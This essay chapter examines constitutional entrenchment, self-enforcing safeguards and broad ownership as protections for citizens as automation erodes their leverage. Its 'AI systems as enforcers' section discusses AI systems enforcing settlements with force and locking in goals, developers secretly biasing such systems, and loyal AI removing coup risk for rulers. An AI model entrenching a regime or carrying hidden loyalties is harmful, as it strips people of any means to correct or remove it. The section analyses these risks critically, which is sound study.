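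### What the dormant amendment was worth

The amendment was worth very little to the people who lost the vote. A Louisianan who was 21 in 1898 would have been 88 when the Voting Rights Act passed. If people discount the future by 10% a year, a right restored after 67 years is worth less than a thousandth of one they can use today. At 2%, it is worth about a quarter. Both figures assume the right is certain to return, which nobody could have known in 1898.

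The Fifteenth Amendment still constrained the people who evaded it. They could not ban Black voters outright, so they used indirect rules, which also excluded many poor white people and which lawyers could later challenge. The Supreme Court relied on the amendment to strike down the grandfather clause and the white primary.

The Fifteenth Amendment was most valuable in 1965, when it allowed Congress to protect voters with an ordinary law, the Voting Rights Act. A new amendment would have needed ratification by 38 of the 50 states, so the eleven former Confederate states could have blocked it with only two allies. The Twenty-fourth Amendment did overcome this obstacle in 1964, with the support of two former Confederate states, but it banned only poll taxes, and only in federal elections.

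The Fifteenth Amendment would not have mattered without people who had the power and the motive to use it. By 1965 these included Northern Black voters, a disciplined protest movement and a president who wanted a strong law. Black Southerners had lost their political power for generations, but other Americans still had some. If automation took away nearly everyone's leverage at once, an unenforced clause would remain in the constitution, but citizens might have no such allies left to get it enforced.

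## Constitutional entrenchment and its evasion

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Citizens who expect to lose leverage have good reason to want it, since a later government with a bare majority could not repeal their protections. Southern states found many ways around the Fifteenth Amendment, for example, but never came close to repealing it, because repeal needs the consent of three quarters of the states. But a determined government may win the larger majority, or find a court that will rule it doesn't need one.

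### Forms of entrenchment

Nearly every modern constitution has a special procedure for amendments, and many combine several hurdles. Böckenförde (2017), in *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, describes the main ones:

| Form | What an amendment needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | More than half of parliament, usually three fifths or two thirds | South Africa: two thirds for most clauses, three quarters for its founding principles |
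| Delay and repeated votes | Two votes on the same text, months apart | Italy |
| Intervening election | One vote before a general election and one after it | The Netherlands, with two thirds at the final vote |
| Referendum | Approval by voters | Denmark, Ireland and Japan, for every amendment |
| Regional consent | Approval by states or provinces | The United States |
| Judicial review | No objection from a court that can strike amendments down | India, whose Supreme Court protects the constitution's "basic structure" |
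| Eternity clause | Nothing is enough, because the constitution forbids the change | Germany and Honduras |

Hurdles to repeal work best when different people control them. Suppose a repeal needs the consent of four bodies, each with a 50% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, one attempt in 16 succeeds, and the protection has a 52% chance of surviving ten attempts. If one party controls all four, they agree or refuse together, so each attempt has a 50% chance of success and the chance of surviving ten falls to about one in a thousand.

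The same hurdles also hinder citizens who want to add a protection. Dutch citizens would have to wait for a general election between the two votes, which could take up to four years. If their leverage halves every three years, they could have only 40% of it left by the final vote. The constitutions that would best protect a new right are therefore often the hardest to add one to in time.

### Germany's eternity clause

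Article 79 of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* lets two thirds of each chamber amend most of the constitution. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state.

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law does not explicitly forbid its own amendment. A government with two thirds of the votes could therefore try to delete it with one amendment and abolish elections with the next. The obvious fix is a clause that also protects itself. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Most German constitutional lawyers think this fix is unnecessary, because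 Article 79(3) would be pointless if parliament could remove it first.

Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, offers a broader reason for rejecting the two-step method. On this theory, the people make the constitution and delegate the power to amend it, so a parliament using that power may alter the constitution but not destroy it. Even a constitution without an eternity clause would have a core that amendments cannot change.

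Politicians have sometimes changed constitutional rules that were declared unamendable. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written after a revolution, protected collective ownership of the main means of production from amendment. Botelho (2019), in *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis*, recounts that the 1989 reforms changed or removed several of the protected provisions with little objection from politicians, scholars or judges.

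Germany's Constitutional Court has never struck down an amendment under Article 79(3), the eternity clause. In 1970, it upheld one that let the state tap telephones without telling the people concerned and without review by an ordinary court, although three of the eight judges dissented. In 2004, it upheld an amendment that let police bug homes, but relied on human dignity, a principle the clause protects, to strike down much of the implementing law.

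### What large samples show

Many constitutions do not last long enough to protect the grandchildren of the people who adopted them. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated that half of national constitutions since 1789 lasted no more than 19 years. They found that constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, probably because people eventually replace a constitution they cannot amend. Botelho cites evidence that extreme flexibility is also dangerous, so moderate difficulty is probably safest.

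The formal amendment procedure may also matter less than lawyers assume. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, found that a country's "amendment culture" predicts constitutional change better than its amendment rule does. They measured this culture by how often the country had amended its previous constitution.

How often a country amended its previous constitution is a questionable measure of its amendment culture. Most democracies that replace their constitutions keep much the same amendment procedure, so a steady rate of amendment could come from the rule instead of the culture. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* adds that the measure makes American culture look extremely resistant to amendment, because nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, the country's short-lived first constitution. Some other studies find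 that stricter rules lead to fewer amendments.

Eternity clauses, which make parts of a constitution unamendable, have become more common. By Roznai's count, 17% of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944 had at least one, compared with 27% of those written between 1945 and 1988 and 53% of those written between 1989 and 2013.

Eternity clauses are popular, but they may not protect democracy. The legal scholar Silvia Suteu warns in *Eternity Clauses in Democratic Constitutionalism* (2021) that they can also protect a dominant group's idea of the nation, or a bargain between elites. In 2008, Turkey's Constitutional Court relied on the unamendable principle of secularism to strike down amendments meant to let women wear headscarves at universities. Parliament had passed the amendments with the votes of 411 of its 550 members.

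### How presidents evade term limits

Presidential term limits are a good test of entrenchment because everyone can see when a president has overstayed. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000. About a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay longer, or about half if the strongest democracies are excluded. About two thirds of the attempts succeeded, and no president ignored the constitution outright.

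| Method | What the president does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes or removes the limit | Failed 40% of the time |
| New constitution | Argues that earlier terms no longer count | Always succeeded |
| Court ruling | Gets judges to interpret the limit away | Failed only once |
| Loyal successor | Governs through a replacement | Failed two thirds of the time |
| Delayed election | Cites political instability | Succeeded about two thirds of the time |

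Amendment was by far the most common method, used in 66% of attempts. Every attempt that used a new constitution succeeded, which is a problem for eternity clauses because they cannot easily bind people who replace the whole text.

Versteeg and colleagues found only one court, in Colombia, that stopped a president from overstaying, and courts contributed to 30% of the successful attempts. Public resistance stopped most of the presidents who failed. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament building.

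These results probably understate what term limits achieve. Two thirds of the presidents who reached their limit made no attempt to stay, and some of them may have expected an attempt to fail. An amendment also gives opponents a public event to organise against, which an ordinary law might not. However, this advantage depends on protesters having leverage.

Term limits may work better when they demand less of a ruler. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be autocrats are more likely to obey a limit that makes them leave office for a term than one that bars them for life, because they can hope to return. Their absence also gives rivals time to grow stronger.

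### Hungary from 2010

In 2013, David Landau coined the term "abusive constitutionalism" for amending or replacing a constitution to make a state significantly less democratic. This is hard to resist because each step can be legal. Hungary is one of his main examples.

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won 263 of the 386 seats in Hungary's parliament, more than the two-thirds majority of 258 needed to amend the constitution. But since 1995 the constitution had required four fifths of members, or 309, to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one, so that no government could write a constitution alone.

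The four-fifths rule did not protect itself, the same loophole as in Article 79(3), and Fidesz used this to delete the rule with a two-thirds vote in July 2010. The following April, Fidesz adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, without the support of any opposition party.

Fidesz weakened the Constitutional Court at the same time. After the court struck down a retroactive tax in 2010, parliament took away most of its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. Fidesz raised the number of judges from 11 to 15 and filled the new seats. In 2013, it amended the constitution to cancel the legal force of the court's rulings from before 2012 and to stop the court from reviewing the content of amendments. It had already forced many ordinary judges out by cutting their retirement age from 70 to 62. The European Union's top court later ruled that cut unlawful.

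It also put much ordinary policy into "cardinal laws", which can be changed only by a two-thirds vote of the members present. According to Molnár (2026), in *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét*, Orbán wanted to bind the next ten governments. Voters could still remove Fidesz from government, but a successor with an ordinary majority would have had to keep many of Fidesz's laws and appointees.

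### What the 2026 election did to the entrenched laws

Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz in April 2026 and won its own two-thirds majority. Hungary's electoral system had made this easier than it sounds:

| Election | Winner | Share of votes | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
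| 2026 | Tisza | 54% | 71% |

A two-thirds rule is meant to make a government negotiate with its opponents, but in Hungary every election winner since 2010 has won two-thirds of the seats on its own. Fidesz did so in 2014 with less than half of the vote. The electoral system that allowed Fidesz to entrench its laws later gave Tisza a large enough majority to undo them.

The new government has moved quickly. In June it limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit covers both Magyar's future terms and Orbán's past ones, according to Bayer's *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (2026). In July, parliament voted 139 to 6 to let itself remove the president, an Orbán-era appointee, if he refuses to sign a constitutional amendment into force. The same amendment limits members of parliament to 12 years and makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, according to New Vision's *Hungary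 approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Fidesz boycotted the vote and called the measure anti-democratic.

Magyar's government has also proposed reducing the number of cardinal laws. Molnár reports that elections, the presidency and the Constitutional Court would keep their special protection, while farmland, the central bank and the state audit office would lose it. The government argues that a democratic majority should be able to govern even if it cannot rewrite the constitution.

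Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, worries about a government with 54% of the vote using Fidesz's own methods against it. By Landau's definition, these changes are abusive only if they leave Hungary less democratic, so the methods alone do not make them abusive. HNonline.sk's *Maďarsku hrozí ústavný chaos. Tisza už chystá reformu, ktorá zmení politické pravidlá* (2026) describes a plan to make the electoral system more proportional, so that no party can easily win a constitutional majority alone. This is a good sign, because an abusive government would be unlikely to give up that advantage.

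The order of these reforms matters. If seats had been proportional to votes, Fidesz's 38% would have been enough to block any amendment this year. Any rules in force when the electoral system changes will therefore be much harder to remove than Orbán's were. *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* (Stan, 2026) reports that Magyar also wants a new constitution. Tisza could still pass one alone before the electoral system changes.

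Orbán's laws might well have survived if Tisza had won 60% of the seats instead of 71%. In Poland, the coalition that defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023 lacked the votes to override the president's veto, and much of its plan to restore independent courts stalled. Hungary is therefore weak evidence that voters can always undo entrenchment, especially once they have lost their leverage.

### Honduras and Colombia

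Honduras's 1982 constitution was meant to permanently limit presidents to one term in a lifetime. It made both the limit and the clause protecting it unamendable. Any official who proposed changing the limit would immediately lose office and be barred from public office for ten years.

In 2009, President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried to hold a vote on calling a constitutional assembly. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power, and the army flew him out of the country. But the presidential term limit was lifted within a few years anyway, without a coup or an amendment. In 2012, while Juan Orlando Hernández was president of Congress, legislators dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. In April 2015, with Hernández by then president of Honduras, the reshaped chamber set the limit aside, holding that it violated political rights and freedom of speech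 protected by the constitution and human-rights treaties. Hernández won a second term in 2017, in an election that international observers considered deeply flawed.

The harshness of the Honduran clause made the judges' task easier, because punishing people for suggesting a reform does restrict free speech. A plain term limit is hard to portray as a threat to free speech.

Colombia's constitution has no eternity clause, but its Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Uribe, who was very popular, had already won a second term after Congress amended the constitution to allow one. In 2009, his supporters in Congress approved a referendum on letting him run again. The court blocked the referendum in February 2010, partly because of irregularities in how supporters had promoted it and partly because a third term would have changed the constitution's basic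 character. Versteeg and colleagues note that one of the court's concerns was that a president who stayed so long could weaken the checks on his power of appointment. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

The court had allowed the first extension in 2005, so Uribe still served twice as long as the original constitution permitted. His supporters also gave up less by obeying the court, because his former defence minister was ready to run in his place, and won. Even so, Colombia's judges, who were still independent, limited presidential terms more effectively with an unwritten principle than the reshaped court in Honduras did with an explicit ban.

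### When entrenchment protects the wrong rules

Entrenchment protects whoever is powerful enough to write the rules. The original United States Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress stop the import of enslaved people before 1808. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War made it irrelevant.

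Economic rules can be just as hard to remove. In 1978, Californians amended their state constitution to cap property taxes and to require a two-thirds vote in the legislature for higher state taxes. The campaign appealed to homeowners, but the cap also covers businesses, which have defended it ever since. In 2020, voters narrowly rejected a measure to tax large commercial properties at their market value. AI companies could seek similar protection, such as a constitutional cap on taxing computing power, and present it as a way to attract investment. Later voters might then need a supermajority to claim a share of the profits.

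Even well-meaning drafters may write poor protections because they misunderstand the technology. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after such models became important. The final law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the Commission change that number. A country that put such a figure in its constitution might need a referendum to update it.

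Böckenförde raises a deeper objection to eternity clauses, which is that one generation has doubtful authority to take such choices away from the next. If an unamendable rule becomes intolerable, people may have to break the whole constitution to get rid of it. This objection is harder than usual to answer when protections are adopted early, because the people who know least about advanced AI would be binding those who will live with it. But the later generation may have no leverage to write rules of its own.

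### Specific clauses and general principles

In January 2026, Amodei suggested a constitutional amendment to guard against mass surveillance using AI. The American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could transcribe the recordings and work out who is loyal. Amodei did not offer a text, but anyone drafting one would have to decide how specific to make it. Supporters of a constitutional right to compute, which would limit the state's power to restrict AI, face the same choice.

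An amendment that said "The government may not record conversations in public places" would be easy for judges to apply, but an agency could evade it by buying recordings from a private company. A general right to be free from automated surveillance would cover purchased recordings too, but judges would have to decide what counts as surveillance.

Courts can apply general constitutional principles to new technology, but they often do so slowly. The Fourth Amendment has banned "unreasonable searches and seizures" since 1791. In 1928, the Supreme Court held that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search. It abandoned that view in 1967, and in 2018 it extended protection to records of a mobile phone's location. Most estimates of how long citizens will keep their leverage are far shorter than the 39 years the Court took to correct its view of wiretapping.

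Income guarantees raise the same problem. If a constitution promised every adult $1,500 a month, 3% inflation would halve its value in about 23 years. A promise to meet "basic needs", as Drago and Laine suggest, would not lose value to inflation, but officials could decide that people need very little. A fixed share of national income per person would adjust by itself and leave less to interpretation, although a government could still manipulate the statistics.

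A constitution could combine the two approaches by using tiers. It could protect a broad principle with its most demanding amendment procedure, as South Africa's does, and put the detailed rules in laws that need a smaller supermajority. These rules should not expire automatically, because citizens might then have to win them again with much less leverage. It would be safer to make parliament review them every few years but keep them in force until it agreed on replacements.

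A rule about human control of the police shows why a broader principle is needed. Suppose a constitution required a human officer to approve every arrest. While each officer handles a few cases a day, officers keep some of the power to refuse that has restrained governments in the past. But if AI later prepares 10,000 arrests at a time and one handpicked officer approves them all with a click, the government has obeyed the rule and no longer needs anyone else's consent. A principle that no small group may command the state's force without the cooperation of many people would give a court grounds to object.

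## Safeguards that enforce themselves

James Madison, who later drafted the American Bill of Rights, doubted that written rights could restrain anyone powerful. In 1788 he told Thomas Jefferson that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated "these parchment barriers" (Levinson, *Parchment and Politics*, 2011). He predicted that if a rebellion frightened the public, no written ban would stop the government from suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court. Abraham Lincoln suspended it in 1861 without waiting for Congress, and kept doing so after the Chief Justice ruled that he had no power to.

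A parchment safeguard exists in a text but gives nobody both the power and the motive to enforce it. A safeguard is self-enforcing if, whenever a ruler might gain by breaking it, some group can stop the breach or make the ruler lose more than they gain, and that group would lose more by standing aside than by acting. Suppose two business partners share a bank account that needs both their signatures for a withdrawal. Each can stop the other from emptying the account, and would lose money by failing to. A note in the chequebook asking both partners to be honest would be a parchment safeguard.

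Levinson adds that the arrangement that gives people this power must be stable. Requiring a second signature protects nobody if one partner can persuade the bank to drop the requirement. Fidesz did roughly this to Hungary's four-fifths rule.

### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can wrong one of two groups, A or B, and fails only if both resist. Suppose each group has an income of 8, the ruler tries to take 3 from B, and resisting costs a group 1. (The numbers are invented.)

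| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | A gets 7, B gets 7, and the ruler fails | A gets 7, B gets 5 |
| **A stands aside** | A gets 8, B gets 4 | A gets 8, B gets 5 |

If nothing but this year mattered, A would do better to stand aside whatever B did. B would expect this and give in.

But next year the ruler may target A. If the groups never help each other and the ruler chooses a victim at random each year, each group loses 1.5 a year on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, A's future losses are worth 13.5 today, far more than the 1 it would lose by helping B. So A should help if B will do the same for A and the ruler, knowing this, will stop targeting either group.

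The ruler can break up this alliance by always robbing B and giving A a share. If A gets 1 of the 3, it has 9 every year and no immediate reason to help B. Southern Democrats similarly used racist propaganda to break up the alliance of Black Republicans and white Populists in North Carolina. But accepting the share is risky for A, because the ruler can turn on A once B is too weak to help.

Weingast applies the model to England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s, Charles II removed his Whig opponents from many town governments, and their Tory rivals went along with it. His successor, James II, then purged Tories as well. Leading men from both parties invited William of Orange to invade in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights that followed listed acts forbidden to a monarch, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. On this reading, the list was valuable because both parties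 now knew which acts they would resist together.

A clear public rule helps because each group has to guess what the other will do. If B considers only the current year, it should resist when it thinks A has more than a one-in-three chance of joining in. B can be fairly confident of that if the constitution sets the day the president must leave office and the president is still there the next morning, but much less confident if the constitution only forbids staying "unreasonably" long. Madison accepted that rights could help in this way against officials who betrayed the public, as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

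### When acting together no longer hurts

Madison assumed that the community had superior force. Levinson notes that minorities with more wealth, arms or organisation have probably ruled more often than majorities. Automation could make it much easier for such minorities to rule.

In the table, B does better by resisting alongside A because together they stop the ruler. They may fail to stop a ruler who has robot police and automated tax offices. In that case B gets 4 by resisting and 5 by giving in, so B does better by giving in even if it is certain of A's help.

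The leverage formula shows that coordination could do little to make up for this. Suppose a general strike would stop 60% of what a government needs, and a very clear constitutional rule raises the chance of the strike from 30% to 100%. If machines can replace only 10% of the loss, the rule raises leverage from 0.162 to 0.54. Once they can replace 95% of it, leverage is just 0.03, even though the strike is certain.

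In an automated economy, a self-enforcing safeguard must rest on power that people keep even when nobody needs their labour. That power might come from owning the machines, controlling the compute they run on, holding a switch that disables weapons, or having a foreign ally. A vote gives people such power only if somebody who already has it insists that the government obey the result.

### Rights that organisations defend

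The best evidence on which written rights governments respect comes from Chilton and Versteeg's 2016 paper, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, and their 2020 book, *How Constitutional Rights Matter*. They distinguish rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the right to form a union, from those they hold as individuals, such as freedom from torture.

In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of the book, Linos describes its tests of whether constitutions protect organizational rights better than individual ones. For each right, the tests compared countries with and without it in their constitutions, and countries before and after they adopted it. Event studies also tracked what happened around the time of adoption, with controls for other differences between countries. Constitutional protection made a difference for religious freedom, unions and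 political parties, but for individual rights it often failed to restrain governments. This pattern did not necessarily depend on a country being democratic or having independent courts.

Chilton and Versteeg's explanation is that unions, parties and religious groups give their members regular benefits, so people stay involved and have something to defend. An organisation can also hire lawyers and sue in its own name, and it survives when its leader goes to prison. Torture victims rarely have such an organisation. Campaign groups such as Amnesty International speak up for them, but a donor who gets address labels has much less at stake than a union member whose contract is under threat.

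In some cases, these organisations can win only delays. Linos likes the book's comparison of constitutional rights to speed bumps, because even a short delay can sometimes stop a plan for good. Rights matter only some of the time, according to an excerpt on the legal blog Summary, Judgment, which suggests that organisations have the most influence over governments that want to look as if they are following the rules.

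Powerful organisations might also explain both why a right is in the constitution and why the government respects it. For years the Russian Orthodox Church did not need to invoke its rights, because it was too powerful for Vladimir Putin to challenge. Linos considers this a convincing example of an organisation protecting a right, but it could equally show that the church's power protected it and the constitutional text had no effect. Data on how governments treat their citizens are also patchy, especially for the most secretive regimes.

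Linos uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a further test and tentatively concludes that religious freedom and the right to unionise suffered less than freedom of movement or the right to education. This is weak support, because governments had medical reasons to close borders and schools.

Automation would affect these organisations differently. A union whose members lose their jobs also loses their dues and its ability to strike. A church or party can keep its members whether or not they work, though it may struggle to replace their donations. An organisation can also form too late. In the book's Polish case study, new protest groups could not stop a government that had already begun to suppress dissent. A law that gave everyone an income from AI could therefore set up an association of recipients at the same time, with elected leaders, its own money and the right to sue.

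### Why politicians accept limits

The existence of courts does not fully explain why governments obey constitutions. Levinson quotes the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, who asked why "people with money and guns ever submit to people armed only with gavels". According to *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), two decades of efforts to build the rule of law in poor and transition countries largely failed, which is a reason to take his question seriously.

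Levinson argues that rules about who makes decisions can become more firmly established than rules about what they decide. A party that loses a vote on taxes has a reason to keep the parliament that outvoted it, because it may win the next vote, whereas a ban on a particular tax gives the losing side no such chance.

Madison expected the branches of government to restrain each other, because each would guard its own power. Levinson thinks this has mostly failed, since politicians usually care more about their policies than about the branch they work in. A senator may be happy to see a president of the same party take over some of the Senate's powers.

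The legal scholar Josh Chafetz replies that Levinson leaves out morality, and that people also obey a constitution because they feel obliged to accept their community's decisions. That seems right, and this sense of obligation probably explains much of the everyday obedience of clerks, judges and soldiers.

Both explanations would weaken if machines did the government's work. A ruler who expects never to lose power has no reason to preserve a parliament in case it becomes useful later. A sense of obligation restrains such a ruler mainly through the people who carry out orders. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, points out that employees can now refuse an unlawful task or tell the public about it, and that a fully automated institution would have no employees to do either.

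### Four questions for any safeguard

Anyone judging a proposed safeguard can ask who would notice a breach, who could stop it, what those people would lose by doing nothing, and whether the answers would change if the government no longer needed anyone's labour. The table applies these questions to three of Amodei's proposals from June 2026.

| Proposal | Who would notice a breach | Who could stop it | What they would lose by standing aside | If labour is not needed |
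|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home | Anyone who saw the weapons | Courts, and the police and soldiers the government still relies on | Police and soldiers could lose their jobs | Fails if the government already owns enough weapons |
| Off switch held by judges or a legal panel | The judges, if they can see the weapons' orders | Whoever holds a working switch | Their authority, and perhaps their freedom | Works if the government cannot disable the switch |
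| Right to AI as capable as the government's when facing government action | The person affected, if the government reveals what it used | Judges who can throw out the case | That person could lose the case, but judges would lose little | Works only while the government obeys judges |

The ban has an unusual advantage, because it would help preserve the ability of human police to refuse orders, which is the power needed to enforce it. Police unions would also have an obvious reason to oppose robot replacements, and they are the kind of organisation Chilton and Versteeg found effective.

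Amodei's proposed ban is weak because it covers only domestic use of autonomous weapons. He accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies, so the government would still have them. A president could obey the ban for years, then break it when it mattered most, with an army that could not refuse orders. Limits on how many weapons the government owns and where it keeps them would be harder to break quickly. But a limit on numbers could conflict with national defence, and governments would be tempted to relax it whenever a rival built more.

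The off switch is meant to address this danger. Amodei wants autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal review panel could hold a switch, and developers could also, or instead, train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority. Judges normally depend on other people to carry out their rulings, so a working switch would turn some of their formal power into actual power.

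A lot would depend on how many judges had to agree to use the switch. Suppose there are nine, and each has an independent 30% chance of being willing to stop an unlawful operation ordered by a popular president. If five must agree, the chance of stopping it is about 10%. If any one of them can act alone, the chance is about 96%. But a switch that one judge can use is also more likely to be used by mistake or for a bribe, which could be disastrous during an invasion. One compromise would let any judge disable weapons inside the country but require a majority to disable those abroad.

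These figures assume that the judges decide independently, which they would not do if one ruler had chosen them all. The reshaped court in Honduras shows how quickly that can happen. The president's engineers might also secretly disable the switch, so someone outside the government would have to test it regularly.

Amodei's proposed right to equally capable AI would cover people and organisations facing regulatory or legal action. It could come from a new reading of the constitutional rights to due process and a lawyer. It would help a small business fighting a regulator whose AI had read every document the firm ever produced. But someone under secret surveillance would not know to claim it, and even an excellent legal argument would not stop a government that ignores its courts.

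Fisher would also give legislatures and courts better AI, so that they could oversee a much faster executive while people stayed in charge. One advantage over giving it only to defendants is that a legislature can refuse to fund a programme. Fisher thinks new laws are necessary but would not be enough without stronger oversight and enforcement.

### AI systems as enforcers

A more radical solution is to have AI systems enforce the settlement. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) suggest in *AGI and Lock-in* that this could solve commitment problems. Groups with different values could design AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise between them, then give those systems the means to enforce it, including military force. In the earlier example, citizens valued a ruler's promise at only 19 because the ruler would pay only when they could revolt. If an AI system were certain to make every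 payment, the promise would be worth 100.

The paper describes several ways to keep such a system faithful to its original goal. Developers could store copies in many places and use error-correcting codes to stop the data from degrading. They could consult a freshly reset copy about difficult cases, or ask many copies and follow the majority. If each of eleven copies had an independent 5% chance of having gone wrong, the majority would be wrong only about six times in a million. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run this way could pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's military and economic powers agreed to it.

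One difficulty is deciding who would write the system's instructions and who could change them. A developer might secretly train it to favour the government. If the government can update the system, it can rewrite the settlement, but if nobody can, citizens are stuck with any mistake. Finnveden and colleagues suggest designing an institution that only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes, can change. That is sensible, but somebody would still have to count the votes and tell the system the result.

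The system might also be unreliable. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They expect it to be easier here, because an enforcer needs only human-level ability and can be slow and expensive to run. But this assumes that the enforcer belongs to a dominant institution that can keep rival AI systems out of use. A slow, human-level enforcer would not be enough to restrain a hostile government with better AI. Extra copies would not help if they all shared a flaw from their training, because they would make the same mistakes.

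The most serious objection is that the methods engineers develop to uphold a fair settlement for centuries could also make a terrible regime permanent. Finnveden and colleagues note that many governments have fallen because the army or security forces turned on them or allowed a coup, and that loyal AI systems would remove this danger for rulers.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that events would go this far. They point out that no institution has ever had the uncontested dominance that the paper assumes, and that liberal democracies exist partly to prevent it. They also see no clear reason why people would want a deal backed by AI when they already have contracts, elections and legislation. Citizens who expect to lose their leverage do have a reason, because they may be unable to enforce those other commitments later. Their ruler has a reason to refuse a deal that would still be binding then,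 so citizens would need to win it while they still have that leverage.

A narrower version seems much safer. Developers could train weapons and government systems to refuse certain orders, such as firing on peaceful protesters, without giving them any power to act on their own. This would imitate the way human soldiers refuse orders, and a mistake would usually leave an order undone rather than start an attack. Amodei's suggestion that weapons could respond to legitimate oversight is similar. The protection would still be only as good as the training, because the machines, unlike soldiers, would not have jobs, relatives or freedom to lose.

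### What to demand first

The case for putting self-enforcing measures first is that citizens may not get another chance to bargain. If they use their leverage to win a clause that nobody can enforce, they will have little protection once that leverage is gone. A written promise may even do harm if it persuades them to stop organising.

However, written rights can be much quicker to win. If citizens' leverage halves every three years, they might have time to pass an amendment but not to build a fund as slowly as Norway did. If it halves every ten years, it makes sense to start with whatever takes longest to build.

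Written rights can also help later movements, as the Fifteenth Amendment helped Black Southerners in 1965. But that took powerful allies, which a future movement might lack.

On balance, self-enforcing measures deserve priority wherever there is time to build them. The most useful written rules are those that keep a government dependent on people in the meantime. For example, a legislature could ban robot police before many existed, which would give citizens more time to secure the protections that take longer to build.

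## Broad ownership of land, shares and AI

A public fund of AI shares would take longer to set up than a ban on robot police, but it could still pay people when nobody needed their work. Ownership usually combines the income from an asset, legal title to it, the right to sell it and control over its use. How well the fund protected people would depend on which of these they had.

Someone who saves for retirement through an index fund has only some of these. She gets income from hundreds of companies, but the fund holds the title to their shares and its manager casts the votes. She can sell her stake in the fund, but she cannot stop one of the companies from selling surveillance software to a dictator. A farmer who owns a field outright has all four, and can leave it unplanted.

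Control gives people the most power, because whoever controls an asset can stop it from producing. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to software it relies on. An ordinary shareholder in those companies could not do this. Legal title helps only while a court or an army will enforce it. Income can pay for lawyers and campaigns, but whoever provides it can often stop paying. The right to sell helps a family through an emergency, but if many families sell, a few buyers may end up with most of the assets.

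### What happened to six transfers

Governments have handed out land and shares to large numbers of people before. The table shows how six of these transfers had turned out about 10 and 30 years later.

| Transfer | Who received it | About 10 years later | About 30 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in South Korea, from 1948 | About a million tenant households | By 1965, 7% of farm households were pure tenants, down from 49% in 1945 | By 1985, tenants farmed about 30% of the land |
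| Land in Taiwan, 1953 | About 195,000 tenant households | Pure tenants had fallen from over a third of farm households to about 15% | About four in five farm households owned all their land |
| Land in the American South, 1865 | About 40,000 freed people | Nearly all had lost it | About a quarter of Black Southern farmers owned land, most of which they had bought |
| Land in Guatemala, 1952 | About 100,000 families | Nearly all had lost it | Fewer than 3% of farms held about two thirds of the farmland |
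| Company vouchers in Russia, 1992 | Nearly all of 148 million people | 22 business groups made about 40% of industrial sales in one large survey | The state and a few business groups controlled most large companies |
| Company vouchers in the Czech Republic, 1992 | About 6 million people in each of two rounds | The largest shareholder typically held about half of a company | Few citizens still held shares from the scheme |

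The land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan lasted because the old landlords could not reverse them. Taiwan's Nationalist government had come from mainland China and owed local landlords nothing. South Korean landlords received government bonds for their land, and wartime inflation soon destroyed most of the bonds' value. Both governments also faced communist rivals who had promised land to peasants, so they had good reason to keep farmers loyal. Since the farmers worked the land themselves, nobody could easily seize it and farm it without them.

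Owning land did not give these farmers much political power, because both countries were dictatorships for most of the next three decades. They also did not keep all of the income from their land. Taiwan's government controlled the supply of chemical fertiliser and made farmers pay for it in rice at a poor rate. In the 1950s, this hidden tax raised more than the income tax.

In January 1865, General William Sherman set aside land along the coast from South Carolina to Florida for freed families, in plots of up to 40 acres. The families received only a "possessory" title, which let them occupy the plots until Congress settled who owned them. President Andrew Johnson began pardoning the former owners that summer and returned the land to them before Congress had acted. The army, which had helped the freed families settle, then evicted many of them.

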